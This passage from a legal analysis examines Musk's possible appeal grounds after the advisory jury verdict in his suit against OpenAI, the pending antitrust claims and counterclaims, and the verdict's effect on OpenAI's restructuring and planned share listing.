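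The jury was advisory. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quoted Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, who said that such a jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals court would review the judge's findings, and federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to state her own findings of fact and conclusions of law. In court on 18 May, Gonzalez Rogers said the evidence supported the jury's finding. That is a lower standard than being persuaded herself, and she sounded more like a judge reviewing a binding verdict.

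Musk could argue that the judge deferred to jurors when she should have decided the question herself. She could fix this by setting out her own findings in writing. If she did not, an appeals court would probably send the case back for her to supply them, which would not give Musk a new trial. He had also agreed that the jury should be advisory on every claim, so he would have little basis to object that its verdict was not binding.

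An argument about the law of time limits might be more promising. In the January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers took the discovery rule from *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions*, a 2013 California Supreme Court decision. That decision also allows a separate time limit for each wrong in a series. A customer said that Canon had repeatedly overcharged him on a copier lease, but he sued too late to recover the first charges. The court let him sue over the more recent ones because each new charge broke the company's duty to him again.

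Musk could argue that the 2023 deal was also a new breach with its own three-year time limit, regardless of what he knew about the earlier deals. This would fit his testimony that he had no objection to the 2019 and 2021 investments. OpenAI could answer that the later deals merely continued a single change from nonprofit to for-profit. If Musk's lawyers did not raise his argument at trial, the appeals court would probably refuse to consider it. If he won on this point, he could seek a remedy only for what the 2023 deal added.

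Musk might also rely on Altman's reassurances. Courts can prevent a defendant from using a time limit if the defendant's own misleading statements caused the delay. Subburam used an AI-assisted process to draft a motion for each side on the time limits and found both strong. But the jurors heard about Altman's text message and the line about investors never expecting a profit, and still found against Musk. He would have to show that the jury instructions stopped them from giving this evidence its proper effect.

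Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on evidence give Musk weaker grounds for appeal. Her two main exclusions, of the attorneys general's decisions and the law firm's investigation of Altman's dismissal, had mostly helped him. She also limited what his expert could say about the dangers of AI, but that testimony had nothing to do with when Musk discovered a breach. The order of the questions on the verdict form is no better a ground, because his lawyers had agreed to it.

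An appeal would be risky for Musk as well. OpenAI could defend its victory on grounds other than timing, including its argument that a donor in his position has no right to sue. That is a question of law, so the appeals court would not have to defer to the January ruling. In that ruling, Gonzalez Rogers relied on a rule that no California court had clearly applied to a donor like Musk. Even if Musk won the appeal on every point, he would still have to prove that there was a trust and that OpenAI broke it.

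### The antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims

Nine claims by Musk's side were left for the second phase. Seven came from federal and California antitrust law, including claims over agreements that restrain competition, monopolization, deals that tie up customers or suppliers, anticompetitive acquisitions and selling below cost to injure rivals. The other two were for unfair competition and false advertising. Several of the nine suited xAI better than Musk as plaintiff, since they alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had harmed a competitor.

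OpenAI had asked the judge to dismiss all of them, and she had not ruled by 22 May, when Savitt described where the case stood. Musk's lawyers were meanwhile preparing for a possible second trial, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). The judge had said that one thing she took from the first trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

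That was a bad sign for the monopolization claim, which requires that a company have the power to dominate a market or a dangerous probability of gaining it. It matters less for a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft used a particular agreement to shut out a rival, though such a claim still requires harm to competition as a whole. When Musk asked for an injunction in November 2024, he offered no sworn statement from any investor to support the alleged boycott of xAI. xAI's growth since then would also make it harder to argue that anyone had kept it out of the market.

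OpenAI's two counterclaims survived Musk's motion to dismiss. OpenAI accuses him of unfair competition and of interfering with its prospective business relationships, partly through the $97.375 billion offer of February 2025, which it calls a sham. It still has to prove both claims. For the interference claim, it would have to identify business it probably would have won and show that Musk's conduct disrupted it. The verdict does not establish any of this, because the jury made no finding about Musk's motives.

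The two sides were also fighting in other courts, in cases that did not depend on the Oakland verdict. In June a federal judge dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of misappropriating its trade secrets through recruitment, The Next Web reported. A separate antitrust case in Texas concerned Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. Apple settled with SpaceXAI (xAI's name since it became part of Musk's company SpaceX), and OpenAI then urgently asked to see the terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. SpaceXAI was still pursuing its claims against OpenAI in that case.

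### The restructuring and the planned share listing

The verdict removed the most immediate legal threat to OpenAI's new structure. Musk had asked the judge to undo the October 2025 restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and order that very large sums be returned to the nonprofit. Once she dismissed his claims, she had no basis for ordering any of these remedies.

The verdict mattered for OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. The restructuring had replaced capped returns with ordinary stock, which is what public investors normally buy. A court order reversing it would have made it unclear what those investors would own and who would run the company. Fortune wrote that the verdict could clear the way for the listing. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, remained on track for what could be one of the largest offerings ever.

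The remaining litigation was a smaller obstacle. To sell shares to the public, OpenAI would have to tell investors about significant lawsuits, including an appeal and the antitrust claims. An appeal would leave a chance, probably a small one, that Musk could ask for the same orders again after a second trial. The longer that took, the harder it would be for a judge to reverse a structure in which thousands of new shareholders had invested.

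Rubinowitz told Piedmont Exedra that the "worst documentary evidence about [OpenAI's] governance" would stay public permanently after the trial. Prospective shareholders can read Brockman's notes and former colleagues' sworn criticism of Altman, which will influence some of them more than the ruling on time limits.

The verdict also did not affect the state officials who supervise OpenAI's charity. The jury ruled only on when Musk knew or should have known of his claims. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were not parties to the trial, and their agreements with OpenAI on safety and the nonprofit's control remain in force whether or not Musk appeals.
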